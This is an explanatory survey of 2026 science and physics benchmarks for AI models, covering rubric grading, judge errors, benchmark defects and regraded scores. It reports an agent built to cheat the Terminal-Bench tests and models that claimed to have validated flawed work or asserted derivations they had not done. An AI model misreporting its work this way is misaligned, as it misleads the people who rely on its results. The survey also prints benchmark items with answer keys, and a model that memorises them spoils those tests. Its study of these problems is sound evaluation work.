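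A ring's stability depends on the number of π electrons that move around it. Rings with 4n + 2 of them are aromatic and especially stable, while rings with 4n are antiaromatic and reactive. An ordinary phthalocyanine has 18 (n = 4), so it is aromatic. The rubric concerns modified rings with 16 or 17 π electrons. The table shows six of the rubric's items, each worth one point.

| Item | Requirement for full credit | Points earned |
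|---|---|---|
| Usual synthesis | The ring forms in one step, which gives little control over the bridging nitrogens | 1 |
| New synthesis | A thiolate helps join four units, and the size of the accompanying metal ion affects whether they close into a ring | 0 |
| Magnetic resonance | Signals reveal antiaromaticity at 16 electrons and an unpaired electron at 17 | 0.5 |
| Electrochemistry | The 16-electron ring can gain one electron, then another | 0.5 |
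| Light absorption | Absorption is weak and broad at 16 electrons, with extra infrared bands at 17 | 0.5 |
| Reactivity | Hydroxide opens the 16-electron ring, and hydrazine enlarges it | 0 |

The answer suggests that modification could raise the electron count to 20 or 22, which is the wrong direction for these molecules. But it earns half points for stating correct general rules, for example that a loss of aromaticity produces unusual magnetic resonance signals. It scores 2.5 of the 6 points in the table. The items missing from the table are worth 4 points, so even full marks on those would bring the answer to only 6.5, which fails.

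This example also shows how hard it is to write a good rubric. The question already includes the fact that traditional methods rely on a one-step reaction, so the answer earned its only full point largely by repeating the question. Similarly, the physics sample gives one point for considering only the first two harmonics of a plasma wave, although the question already allows this simplification. Other items are so specific that a chemist who proposed a different workable synthesis could get no points for it, because the rubric credits only the thiolate route.

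In a second chemistry task, the solver must explain how a soluble polymer turns into one that may conduct electricity. One rubric item is for recognising that each repeating unit loses two electrons and two protons, which follows from the two structures. Another gives a point only for proposing that the amine and the oxidant form a particular complex. This mechanism is only "proposed" in the rubric, so chemists may not have settled the question, yet a solver who gave a plausible alternative would lose the point.

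### From 25% to 63% on the Research part

In the first results, GPT-5.2 scored highest on the Olympiad part, with 77%, and tied with GPT-5 for the highest score on the Research part, with 25%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* lists 71% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.5, 66% and 16% for Grok 4, and 12% and less than 1% for GPT-4o. On the Research part, models did best in chemistry, followed by biology and then physics, but these differences are uncertain because each subject has only 20 tasks.

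*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system trained for long tasks with files, web search and code, gives the highest Research scores known by late 2026. A single agent passed 55.0% of the tasks, and a team of agents passed 63.3%. OpenAI tested its models without web access, and the tasks have been public since December 2025, so the rise from 25% may partly reflect web search or contamination.

The Apodex results also show how sensitive the pass rate is to the 7-point threshold. The team's average rubric score was 6.9 and the single agent's was 6.7, but the team's pass rate was 8.3 percentage points higher, or five more tasks out of 60. A small improvement on answers just below the threshold can raise the pass rate substantially while barely changing the average score.

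### PRL-Bench: research articles as long tasks

FrontierScience has only 20 Research tasks in physics. For *PRL-BENCH*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a larger set from 100 articles published in *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out experimental work and papers that required large datasets, heavy computing or specialised software. Working with more than ten experts, they turned each article into a task with several subtasks, answers, rubric points and a full solution. Each task gives a research goal but leaves the model to choose the method. Most subtasks are independent, which limits the damage from an early mistake. Models could run code but not search the web, where they might have found the original article.

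The published sample task is a simulation of a lattice gauge theory, which describes fields on the links of a grid. In its last part, the solver creates a disturbance and finds a local quantity and the total energy at three later times. Energy is conserved, so the answer key gives the same energy, −34.64316, all three times. The solver earns a point for each of the three energies and another for recognising conservation, so four of the eight points listed for this part depend on one number and one principle. The part's heading gives it only five points, and the judge has to resolve the discrepancy.

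Another answer in the same task is a second derivative of −179.0345184105. The simulation method is approximate, so a sound calculation with different numerical settings might match only the first few digits, and the judge's prompt sets no tolerance. The printed task also splits the energy formula into three terms without defining them, so a solver has to guess what the coupling g multiplies, and a different convention would change the derivative. If other tasks have similar gaps, those gaps have lowered the scores.

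| Model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 40.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.9 |

Each score is the average partial credit over five attempts per task, so 44.3 does not mean that Gemini solved 44% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 came fifth with GPT-5 as the judge, so any bias toward OpenAI's models was too weak to put one at the top.

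The judge also classified the error in each failed subtask. For most models, about half the errors came from choosing an unsuitable formula or physical model, and between a fifth and a third were mistakes in calculation. But 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers. It often restarted a derivation several times and added assumptions as it went. Zhang, Tan and colleagues see this mainly as a weakness in planning long tasks.

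### PHYRD: published results and changed conditions

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tried to separate reproducing a known result from working out a new one. The 63 Reproduce problems require derivations of published results. The 43 Discover problems change an assumption or object from a paper, and the solver must work out what follows. The team first maps which formulas and conditions in a paper depend on which others, then either chooses a result to derive or changes a condition and finds out which arguments still hold. A solver who sees only the problem statement tests each draft.

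Each problem has three to nine parts. A part earns credit only if its result, the requested argument and the conditions are all correct, and a problem counts as solved only if every part earns credit. For example, one part requires two independent derivations of the paths of light in a slightly distorted spacetime. DeepSeek v4 Pro completed the first but only asserted that the second gave the same result, so it earned no credit for that part, although its answer would have passed a test that checked only the final result.

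A Discover problem about three polynomials, Q, R and S, shows a more basic error. DeepSeek assumed that if every pair shares a root, all three must share one. But take

Q = (1 − t)(1 − 2t)(1 − 3t), R = (1 − t)(1 − 4t), S = (1 − 2t)(1 − 4t)

Q and R share the root 1, Q and S share ½, and R and S share ¼. No root is common to all three, so their product has three double roots instead of the triple root that DeepSeek inferred.

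The table gives the share of problems that each model solved completely.

| Model | Reproduce, no tools | Discover, no tools | Discover, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.1% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.0% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.4% | 18.6% | 39.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.2% | 23.3% | 37.2% |

A model that relied on remembered derivations should do worse when the conditions change. Qwen, Kimi and GLM scored 21 to 34 points lower. DeepSeek's drop of 9 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 6 are small enough to be chance. Memory could have helped with the Reproduce problems, since 26 of the 63 come from seven string theory papers written between 1997 and 2002, some of them among the most cited in the field. Of the 43 Discover problems, 37 start from papers posted in July or August 2026, and the changed conditions make it unlikely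 that the exact answers were in any model's training data. GPT-5.6 Sol's 74.4% on Discover is therefore good evidence that it can derive new results.

The drops are weaker evidence that the other models depend on memory. The two sets contain different problems, rather than original and changed versions of the same problems, so they may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Discover problems also have more parts on average, 5.2 compared with 4.4. If a model had an 85% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, the extra parts alone would lower its share of solved problems from about 49% to 43%.

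Test conditions also differed. Without tools, Qwen had a limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning on the Discover problems. With tools, the limit was eight times as high, and Qwen solved 17 problems instead of 8. Without tools, GLM gave no final answer to six of the problems. Part of the apparent dependence on memory may therefore come from having too few tokens to finish. Testing the original and changed versions of the same problem under equal conditions would give a clearer comparison.

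On Reproduce, 20 of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong were incomplete or lacked support, including cases where it stated a result without the requested derivation. This would be typical of a model that remembers the result, but it could also come from answering too briefly. On the Discover problems that models answered both with and without tools, calculation errors across all models fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them, while conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. Code can correct a coefficient, but it helps less when a model has misunderstood which assumptions apply.

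### How often model judges are wrong

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, with GPT-5 mini on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and set aside 14 caused by faulty problems or answer keys. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

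This figure covers only the answers on which the two judges disagreed, so it does not show that Omni-Judge was usually wrong. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or 7%, and GPT-5 mini misgraded about 10. The true numbers are probably higher, because the comparison misses cases where both judges made the same mistake.

Most of Omni-Judge's errors came from failing to recognise equivalent answers. In one problem, the answer key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the formula gives 20/3, which also rounds up to 7. The two expressions are equal for every n, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because they looked different.

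Such errors can change which model appears best. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with GPT-5 mini as the judge, but not with Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge's score for Gemini was 3.3 points below GPT-5 mini's on the easiest problems and 12 points below on the hardest. A weak judge may therefore distort scores most on difficult benchmarks, where authors most need to compare strong models.

A better judge can still give the wrong verdict if the answer key is faulty. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits others, such as m = 9 and n = 2, for which 85 / 17 = 5. GPT-5's answer covered all the solutions. GPT-5 mini rejected it because it was told to trust the key, as FrontierScience's judge must trust the rubric. Omni-Judge accepted it. OpenProblemBench has no answer key, so a judge has to assess the mathematics directly.

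The mathematics judges only had to compare final answers, so grading by rubric may be harder than their error rates suggest. On QFT-Bench, the judge agreed with experts far less often about derivations than about final answers.

### The case for rubrics and the case against them

The strongest reason to use rubrics is that they can test explanations and arguments, which a final-answer check misses. They also show where a solution went wrong. On PHYRD's Reproduce problems, for example, 78 of the 133 incomplete answers missed just one part. Programs that check final answers make mistakes too. Ansari and colleagues traced most of the apparent model errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics to the benchmarks' rule-based graders. On UGPhysics, which also uses a model judge, grader errors explained only 3 of 22 cases.

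But a few misgraded items can change the result. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and the judge grades each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. An answer that deserves 7 points would then fail about 26% of the time, and one that deserves 6 would pass about 14% of the time. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this noise, but it does not correct a judge that consistently misgrades the same item.

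Averaging the points without a threshold avoids this problem but can hide unfinished work. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests whether agents complete scientific workflows, reports an average score of 94.9 in one field where no system completed a single task. PHYRD is more informative because it reports separate figures for parts and whole problems. On Reproduce, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right but solved only 68% of the problems.

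Newer benchmarks try to make rubric grading more reliable. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), physicists write the rubrics for tasks based on their own research, since they know which steps matter. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol grades each submission and then reviews selected parts of its first assessment. Five experts with physics training checked 200 of the resulting decisions. The second pass can catch a careless reading, but it may repeat a mistake in physics because the same model does both passes. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the seven models tested, so it grades its own submissions.

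## SciCode and Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks checked by running code

Grading with a rubric requires a judge who can follow an argument, but much scientific work produces code, which a program can run to check the output. TPBench and CritPt run short functions, most of which contain a finished formula. SciCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierPhysics usually require models to write the software that does the calculation.

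### How SciCode tests a computation

Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 80 problems for *SciCode*, mainly from scripts that scientists use in their own work. The problems cover 16 subfields of mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem is divided into steps, and each step requires one Python function. Fifteen problems are for development, and the other 65, with 288 steps in total, form the test set.

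For every step, a scientist wrote a reference function and several test inputs. The grader runs the model's function on these inputs and typically accepts an output x if it is close enough to the reference output y:

|x − y| ≤ a + r·|y|

Here a is an absolute tolerance and r is a relative one. With a = 0 and r = 10⁻⁵, 3.1416 passes as a value of π and 3.142 fails. Tests need a tolerance because computers round their results and numerical methods approximate, so two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit. Some tests also compare the output with a published result or an exact solution. A model solves a problem only if every step passes.

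### The Haldane problem in three steps

One published problem concerns the Haldane model, which describes electrons on a honeycomb lattice. For some parameter values, the material insulates in its interior but conducts along its edges. The Chern number, an integer, is 1 or −1 in this state and 0 in an ordinary insulator. The task is to map the Chern number for different values of m/t₂ and φ, where m sets the energy difference between the two kinds of lattice site, t₂ is the strength of hopping between second-nearest neighbors, and φ is a phase that electrons pick up on these hops.

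**Step 1.** The first function returns a 2 × 2 matrix that determines the electron energies at momentum k. One of its components is

d₃(k) = m − 2t₂ sin φ · Σ sin(k·bᵢ)

where the sum runs over three vectors bᵢ between second neighbors.

**Step 2.** The second function computes the Chern number. It divides momentum space into small squares of side δ and finds the electron state at each corner. For each square, it multiplies the overlaps between neighboring states around the edge and takes the phase F of the product. The Chern number is

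c = (1/2π) Σ F

In step 3, the last function repeats this for N values of m/t₂ from −6 to 6 and N values of φ from −π to π.

A physicist can check the map by hand. The gap between the two energy bands can close only at two momenta, where d₃ equals m + 3√3 t₂ sin φ and m − 3√3 t₂ sin φ. The Chern number is nonzero when these values have opposite signs, so when

|m/t₂| < 3√3 |sin φ|

At φ = π/2 the limit is about 5.2. A ratio of 2 therefore gives 1 or −1, and a ratio of 6 gives 0. The condition does not depend on t₁, the strength of hopping between nearest neighbors, so the three combinations of t₁ and t₂ in the published tests should all produce the same map.

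The problem text does not specify which of the two bands to use or how to fit the grid to the momentum region. The bands have opposite Chern numbers, but most physicists would take the lower one because electrons fill it first. With the published test settings, the region is 17.3 squares wide, and a programmer can round this number or adjust the squares to fit. The results differ slightly, so both programs pass only if the tolerance is large enough.

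In SciCode's hardest setting, models had to build on their own earlier functions and were given no scientific background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in 2024, solving 26.0% of the steps and 4.6% of the 65 problems. GPT-4o solved almost as many steps, 25.0%, but only one problem. When the prompt included background written by scientists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12.3% of the problems.

### SciCode-Verified

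By July 2026, the leading models solved 53% to 60% of the steps on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same as its predecessor. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this plateau to faults in the benchmark. They checked all 65 test problems, as others had checked 500 software tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could cause the tests to reject a correct solution, and 58 of the 64 problems they kept had at least one such defect. They corrected those 64 problems and dropped the other one, which had no unique answer.

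The table covers the 177 defects that only someone who knows the subject would recognise. Most of the other defects were slips such as garbled text and mismatched function definitions.

| Defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | Two valid ways to factorize a matrix differ in the sign of one column |
| Wrong reference answer | 33 | A sign error makes a transfer matrix non-unitary |
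| Dependence on random numbers | 22 | A helium simulation has to follow one particular random sequence |
| Test too weak | 14 | A symmetric input lets a flawed algorithm pass |
| Tolerance too tight | 13 | The relative tolerance is 10⁻¹⁵, close to the computer's rounding error |
| Instructions contradict the answer | 9 | An image filter includes frequencies that the prompt excludes |
| Answer not reproducible | 9 | No standard method gives the stored result for a laser beam passing through lenses |

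In the filter problem, a model followed the instructions but failed because its output differed from the reference on about 0.45% of the boundary pixels. For the helium simulation, Hu and colleagues replaced the comparison with a physical criterion, so a program now passes if its average energy is within 0.05 hartree of the known ground-state energy.

They then ran 12 models on both versions, with the scientific background included. The table shows six of them.

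| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Problems, original | Problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

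Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most problems on the original version, 17, but came sixth on the corrected one. Only six problems in the original version were free of defects that reject correct solutions, so it must have avoided the defect on at least 11, perhaps because it happened to choose the same convention as the reference.

Corrected instructions could also make a problem easier by hinting at the method. To separate this effect from that of correcting the tests, Hu and colleagues regraded the models' original code with the corrected tests. GPT-5.5's score rose from 160 to 200 of 287 steps, then to 273 when it attempted the problems again with the corrected instructions. About a third of its gain therefore came from better grading, and the rest from a combination of clearer instructions and chance variation between attempts. The team reviewed its own corrections, so an outside check would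 be useful.

The background text supplies much of the science. Without it, GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of the corrected problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 51.6%. In one problem, the prompt gave an unusual version of a finite-element method, but three models used the textbook version unless the background repeated the equations. Models made the same kind of substitution on QFT-Bench and CMT-Benchmark.

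### Terminal-Bench-Science

SciCode specifies each function the model must write, and therefore much of the method. In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team, which also builds tests for software agents, released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, whose 70 tasks cover whole workflows. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent types commands in a terminal and produces files such as data, code or proofs, which the tests then check in a separate environment.

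Researchers submitted 920 task proposals, and reviewers approved 464 for development. Experts then checked the science and the tests. Trial runs tested the reference solution and an agent that tried to cheat. The team adjusted the difficulty to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions set a target of 10% to 20% of tasks solved at release. Opus 5 had the highest score at launch, 30.0%, but the launch scores partly reflect this selection.

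One medical task concerns melanoma patients who received an antibody against PD-1, a receptor that restrains immune cells. The agent has to find how the positions of immune cells differ between patients who responded and those who did not. The data come from imaging mass cytometry, a technique that labels proteins in a tissue sample with metals and maps where each metal occurs. Segmentation masks show which pixels belong to which cell.

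The agent first uses the protein markers to identify each cell's type, such as tumor cell or T cell. In each imaged region, it then reconstructs the tumor areas and measures how far every immune cell is from the tumor's border. The distance has a sign that shows whether the cell is inside or outside. Finally, the agent compares how deeply immune cells have entered the tumors of the two patient groups.

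Each stage depends on the one before. If one analyst draws the border 20 micrometers farther out than another, a cell that was 15 micrometers outside the tumor is now 5 micrometers inside. Both borders may be defensible, so a test of the distances is fair only if the instruction defines the border or the tolerance allows for the difference. The comparison also shouldn't treat thousands of cells from one patient as independent evidence about who responds to treatment. Another task, about lakes on the Greenland ice sheet, avoids some of this ambiguity by giving the agent an expert's written protocol for classifying how each lake drained.

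Snorkel AI, which helps fund *Terminal-Bench-Science*, hosts a leaderboard for it that includes models released up to 22 September 2026. The table shows the share of successful attempts in each field, with three attempts per task.

| Field | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6% | 54.4% | 38.6% | 29.8% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 37.3% | 27.5% |
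| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| Engineering | 9 | 70.4% | 63.0% | 48.1% | 29.6% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 80.4% | 76.5% | 41.2% | 25.5% |
| All | 70 | 68.1% | 63.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Models released within about two months of Opus 5 more than doubled the best score. The differences between fields are much less certain. Earth science, for example, has only eight tasks, with 24 attempts per model. The published standard error of 3.2 points for GPT-6 Astra's overall score assumes that all 210 attempts are independent. If attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 5.6 points.

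### FrontierPhysics: from a research brief to a manuscript

Terminal-Bench-Science excludes open-ended work such as literature reviews, but *FrontierPhysics* (November 2026) includes it. Forty-two physicists created its 56 tasks by turning their own research projects into short briefs like those a supervisor might give. An agent has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the calculations or simulations, and submit numerical results and a paper.

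In one task, a laser excites a chain of atoms. The agent has to find the critical detuning, the laser setting above which every second atom tends to be excited because excited neighbors repel each other. This phase transition becomes sharp only in long chains, but the agent's simulated laboratory device holds at most three atoms. The agent therefore has to measure the device, build an accurate model from the measurements, simulate longer chains and extrapolate.

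The tests check several results along the way. To locate the transition, the agent multiplies the strength of the alternating pattern by a factor that depends on the chain's length L, so that the curves for different lengths cross near the critical setting. For a chain with open ends the factor is

sin(π/(L + 2))^(−1/8)

whereas the usual formula for the interior of a large system is L^(1/8). From L = 7 to L = 11, the first factor grows by 4.6% and the second by 5.8%. A test of this ratio can show whether the agent chose the right method, even if its final value for the detuning happens to be close.

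A program first checks the numerical results. A reviewer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, then grades the paper with a rubric and can also inspect the code and the record of the agent's work. Some rubric items are "blockers", which every valid solution must satisfy. If the numerical tests and all blockers pass, the remaining items determine the score:

S = 100 · Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

Each item has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 10 and earns sᵢ = 0, 1 or 2 points. If any numerical test or blocker fails, the score S is zero. In the atom-chain task, the extrapolation and the model of the chain each have a weight of 8, the synthesis of the literature 5, and the use of suitable sources 2. If these were the only items and earned 1, 2, 1 and 2 points respectively, the score would be 100 × 33/46, or about 72.

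| Model | Numerical tests passed | Blockers passed too | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 21.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 6.5 |

Opus 5.5 passed the numerical tests in 77 of 168 attempts, but 31 of these then failed a blocker. Its successful papers earned about 95 points on average, so the blockers affect its result far more than the rubric's minor criteria.

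The number of passes depends somewhat on the reviewer. When Opus 5.5 regraded papers from an earlier round, it passed 44 of its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of Opus 5.5's papers. For GPT-6 Astra's papers, the two reviewers gave 26 and 25 passes. The reviewer also graded the physicists' own manuscripts or similar material for 33 tasks, and these scored 96.2% on average. The rubrics therefore accept good human work, but the same physicists wrote them, so a colleague with a different approach might score lower.

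### Valid work that fails and unsound work that passes

Physicists examined all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which ran at one effort level below the maximum. They cited a lack of rigor in 48% of the 143 recorded failures, poor physical intuition in 34% and problems with the literature in 27%; a failure could have more than one cause. Errors in the physics itself were less common.

Many of these failures would be hard to detect from a single number. In a cosmology task, the agent's program had to measure a characteristic distance in the clustering of galaxies, but it returned a precise distance even for data without the signal. A plausible result from real data would therefore have been weak evidence that the program worked. In a polymer task, the agent kept a wrong sign while adjusting other parameters and then claimed to have validated its model. Agents also often checked a result with a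 method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

Convergence checks are another example. A numerical result is reliable only if it stays nearly the same when the grid becomes finer or the simulation longer. In SciCode's Haldane problem, the grid spacing is an input, so the model does not have to make this check. Agents in FrontierPhysics often choose such settings themselves. In one simulation, they divided a surface too coarsely, and the resulting battery models failed at other currents and temperatures. Tests under several conditions can catch this error, which a single test point might miss.

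The physicists judged that nine of the 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures, and counting them as passes raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. In one, the calculation was right, but the task required such a large grid that the program hit a run-time error. A fluid dynamics task did not state how accurate the solution had to be, so an agent could reasonably stop too early. Other failures had little to do with science, as in a neutrino search where the analysis was correct but the program tried to save a temporary file in a read-only folder.

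Tests that are too weak are harder to find, because a reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass. In one SciCode test, a program had to generate six independent vectors, but the symmetric input allowed only four, so a flawed program could pass without completing the calculation. Hu and colleagues counted only eight defects that made tests too weak, but there may be more. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used an AI auditor to look for errors in SciCode solutions. In a sample of 20 warnings about code that had passed, some concerned tests too weak to tell different outputs apart, but the study did not establish which warnings identified real defects.

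## The 2026 expert regrading of six physics benchmarks

Faulty tests had greatly lowered models' scores on SciCode, and scores on physics benchmarks looked suspiciously low too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt and 47% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, while physicists who used such models in their own research reported much stronger results. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, published an audit of six physics benchmarks to investigate this gap.

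The low scores were plausible given models' weaknesses in research, but something besides ability seemed to be holding them down. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, points out that the hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation to do. In 1983, for example, Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect by guessing a wave function for a vast number of interacting electrons, too many for any computer to handle directly. Sous, who helped design the audit, also finds that models drift during a research project and forget what they have already established. These weaknesses should matter less on a benchmark, because each problem states what to calculate. GPT-6 Astra also did no better on CritPt than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

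### The questions and the three labels

Three of the six benchmarks had not been examined this way before. UGPhysics contains undergraduate exercises, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced ones. PHYBench has 500 questions, from high-school to olympiad level, proposed by physics students. All three draw on public material, so models may have seen some of the problems in training. Experts wrote original questions for the other three benchmarks: CMT-Benchmark, CritPt and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics).

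The team randomly sampled 100 text-only questions each from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. It used the 100 PHYBench questions with published solutions, having asked the benchmark's makers for the rest but not received them. It also tested all 202 text-only questions in HLE-Physics and all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark. Physicists reviewed 56 of the 70 test challenges in CritPt.

Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed problems in their own subfields and labelled each case a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question that has a correct answer key. A missing assumption counted as a benchmark error if the intended answer depended on it and a solver could not infer it from the question.

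Reviewers first checked the question and its answer key, and looked for a model error only if both were sound. If a model reasoned badly about a faulty question, reviewers therefore recorded only a benchmark error. This rule is sensible for finding bad questions, but it means the model may have made more errors than were counted.

For HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and a question went to review only if the grader rejected all of them. It had one attempt at each PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics question. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers examined every question in the audit set, whether or not the model had solved it. Ansari and colleagues asked these reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. One reviewer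 handled each problem and could use AI tools, but had to verify the result independently.

| Benchmark | Reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 failed questions | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed questions | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed questions | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failed questions | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 questions | 30 | unknown | 2 |
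| CritPt | 56 challenges | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 error cases, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. The first four rows classify 250 rejected answers, of which 12 were model errors. The last two rows were counted differently. They include faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol may have answered as intended, and they omit grader errors because the team didn't have the original graders' verdicts on individual questions.

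The team dropped every question with a benchmark error from the first four sets. It repaired 29 of the 30 faulty problems in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt, the other two sets, and dropped the three it could not repair.

### A correct rope tension that scored zero

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls lie on a smooth surface, touching each other, with a rope around them at the height of their centers. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

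The four centers form a regular tetrahedron, so each line from the top ball to a lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). The three contact forces N together support the top ball:

3N · √(2/3) = P, so N = P/√6

The horizontal part of each force is N/√3, or P/(3√2), and pushes a lower ball outward. The two stretches of rope that leave this ball form an angle of 60° and pull it back with a combined force of √3 T. Setting the two equal gives

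T = P / (3√6)

This was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The answer key gives √6 P/18, which is the same formula with the numerator and denominator multiplied by √6. Both equal about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader measures how many edits would turn one written formula into the other, and it gave the model 0 out of 100. Substituting any number for P would have shown that the answers agree.

The same grader rejected 5mRω² because the key was 5mω²R. On PRISM-Physics, another rule-based grader rejected a four-part answer about a diver sinking through water, although every part matched the key. The key gave one depth as (5/2) ln 10 meters, or 5.76 meters, and the model gave only the decimal.

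Such graders can also make scores unstable. In the run used for the audit, the PRISM-Physics grader accepted 26 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 100 answers. In the separate run that produced the published score, it accepted an average of 13 per attempt. Both runs used the same model and questions, so differences in how the model wrote its answers may have caused much of the gap.

### Questions without one right answer

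CritPt's challenge 44 is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which each spin on a honeycomb lattice interacts with its three neighbors through its x, y or z component, depending on the direction of the bond. In the challenge, all three couplings equal 1, and the lattice is small, with its opposite edges joined. Solvers must find the number of ground states, how many of them are in the flux-free sector, and their energy to three decimal places.

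The original problem did not write out the formula for the energy. Some physicists write it with Pauli matrices σ, whose values are 1 and −1, while others use spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are ½ and −½. For any two spins,

S_i S_j = ¼ σ_i σ_j

so the same coupling gives energies that differ by a factor of four. On an infinite lattice, for example, the ground-state energy per unit cell is about −1.575 in the first convention and −0.394 in the second. The number of ground states does not depend on this factor, but CritPt requires every part of an answer to be right. A solver who chose the other convention would have lost all credit. The reviewer fixed the problem by adding the formula:

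H = −Σ σᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σ σᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σ σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ

where the sums run over the x, y and z bonds respectively.

Some faults are much simpler. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor a speed. It also tells the solver to choose from a missing list of options. The answer key gives 33 nanoseconds, but GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient.

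An HLE-Physics question has a wrong key because of an arithmetic slip. One observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer. Motion changes the individual angles, but in relativity this combination is the same for all observers:

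(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

It equals 1 for the first observer, so it must also equal 1 for the second. The requested ratio is therefore

(1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

or about 0.59. The key was −√2. It could not have been right, because 1 − cos θ is never negative.

### Scores before and after

After the review, Ansari and colleagues retested three models and graded all six sets with a model judge adapted from the one used for Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows average scores over four attempts (mean@4), except for the original CritPt scores, which come from Artificial Analysis and are averages over five attempts.

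| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
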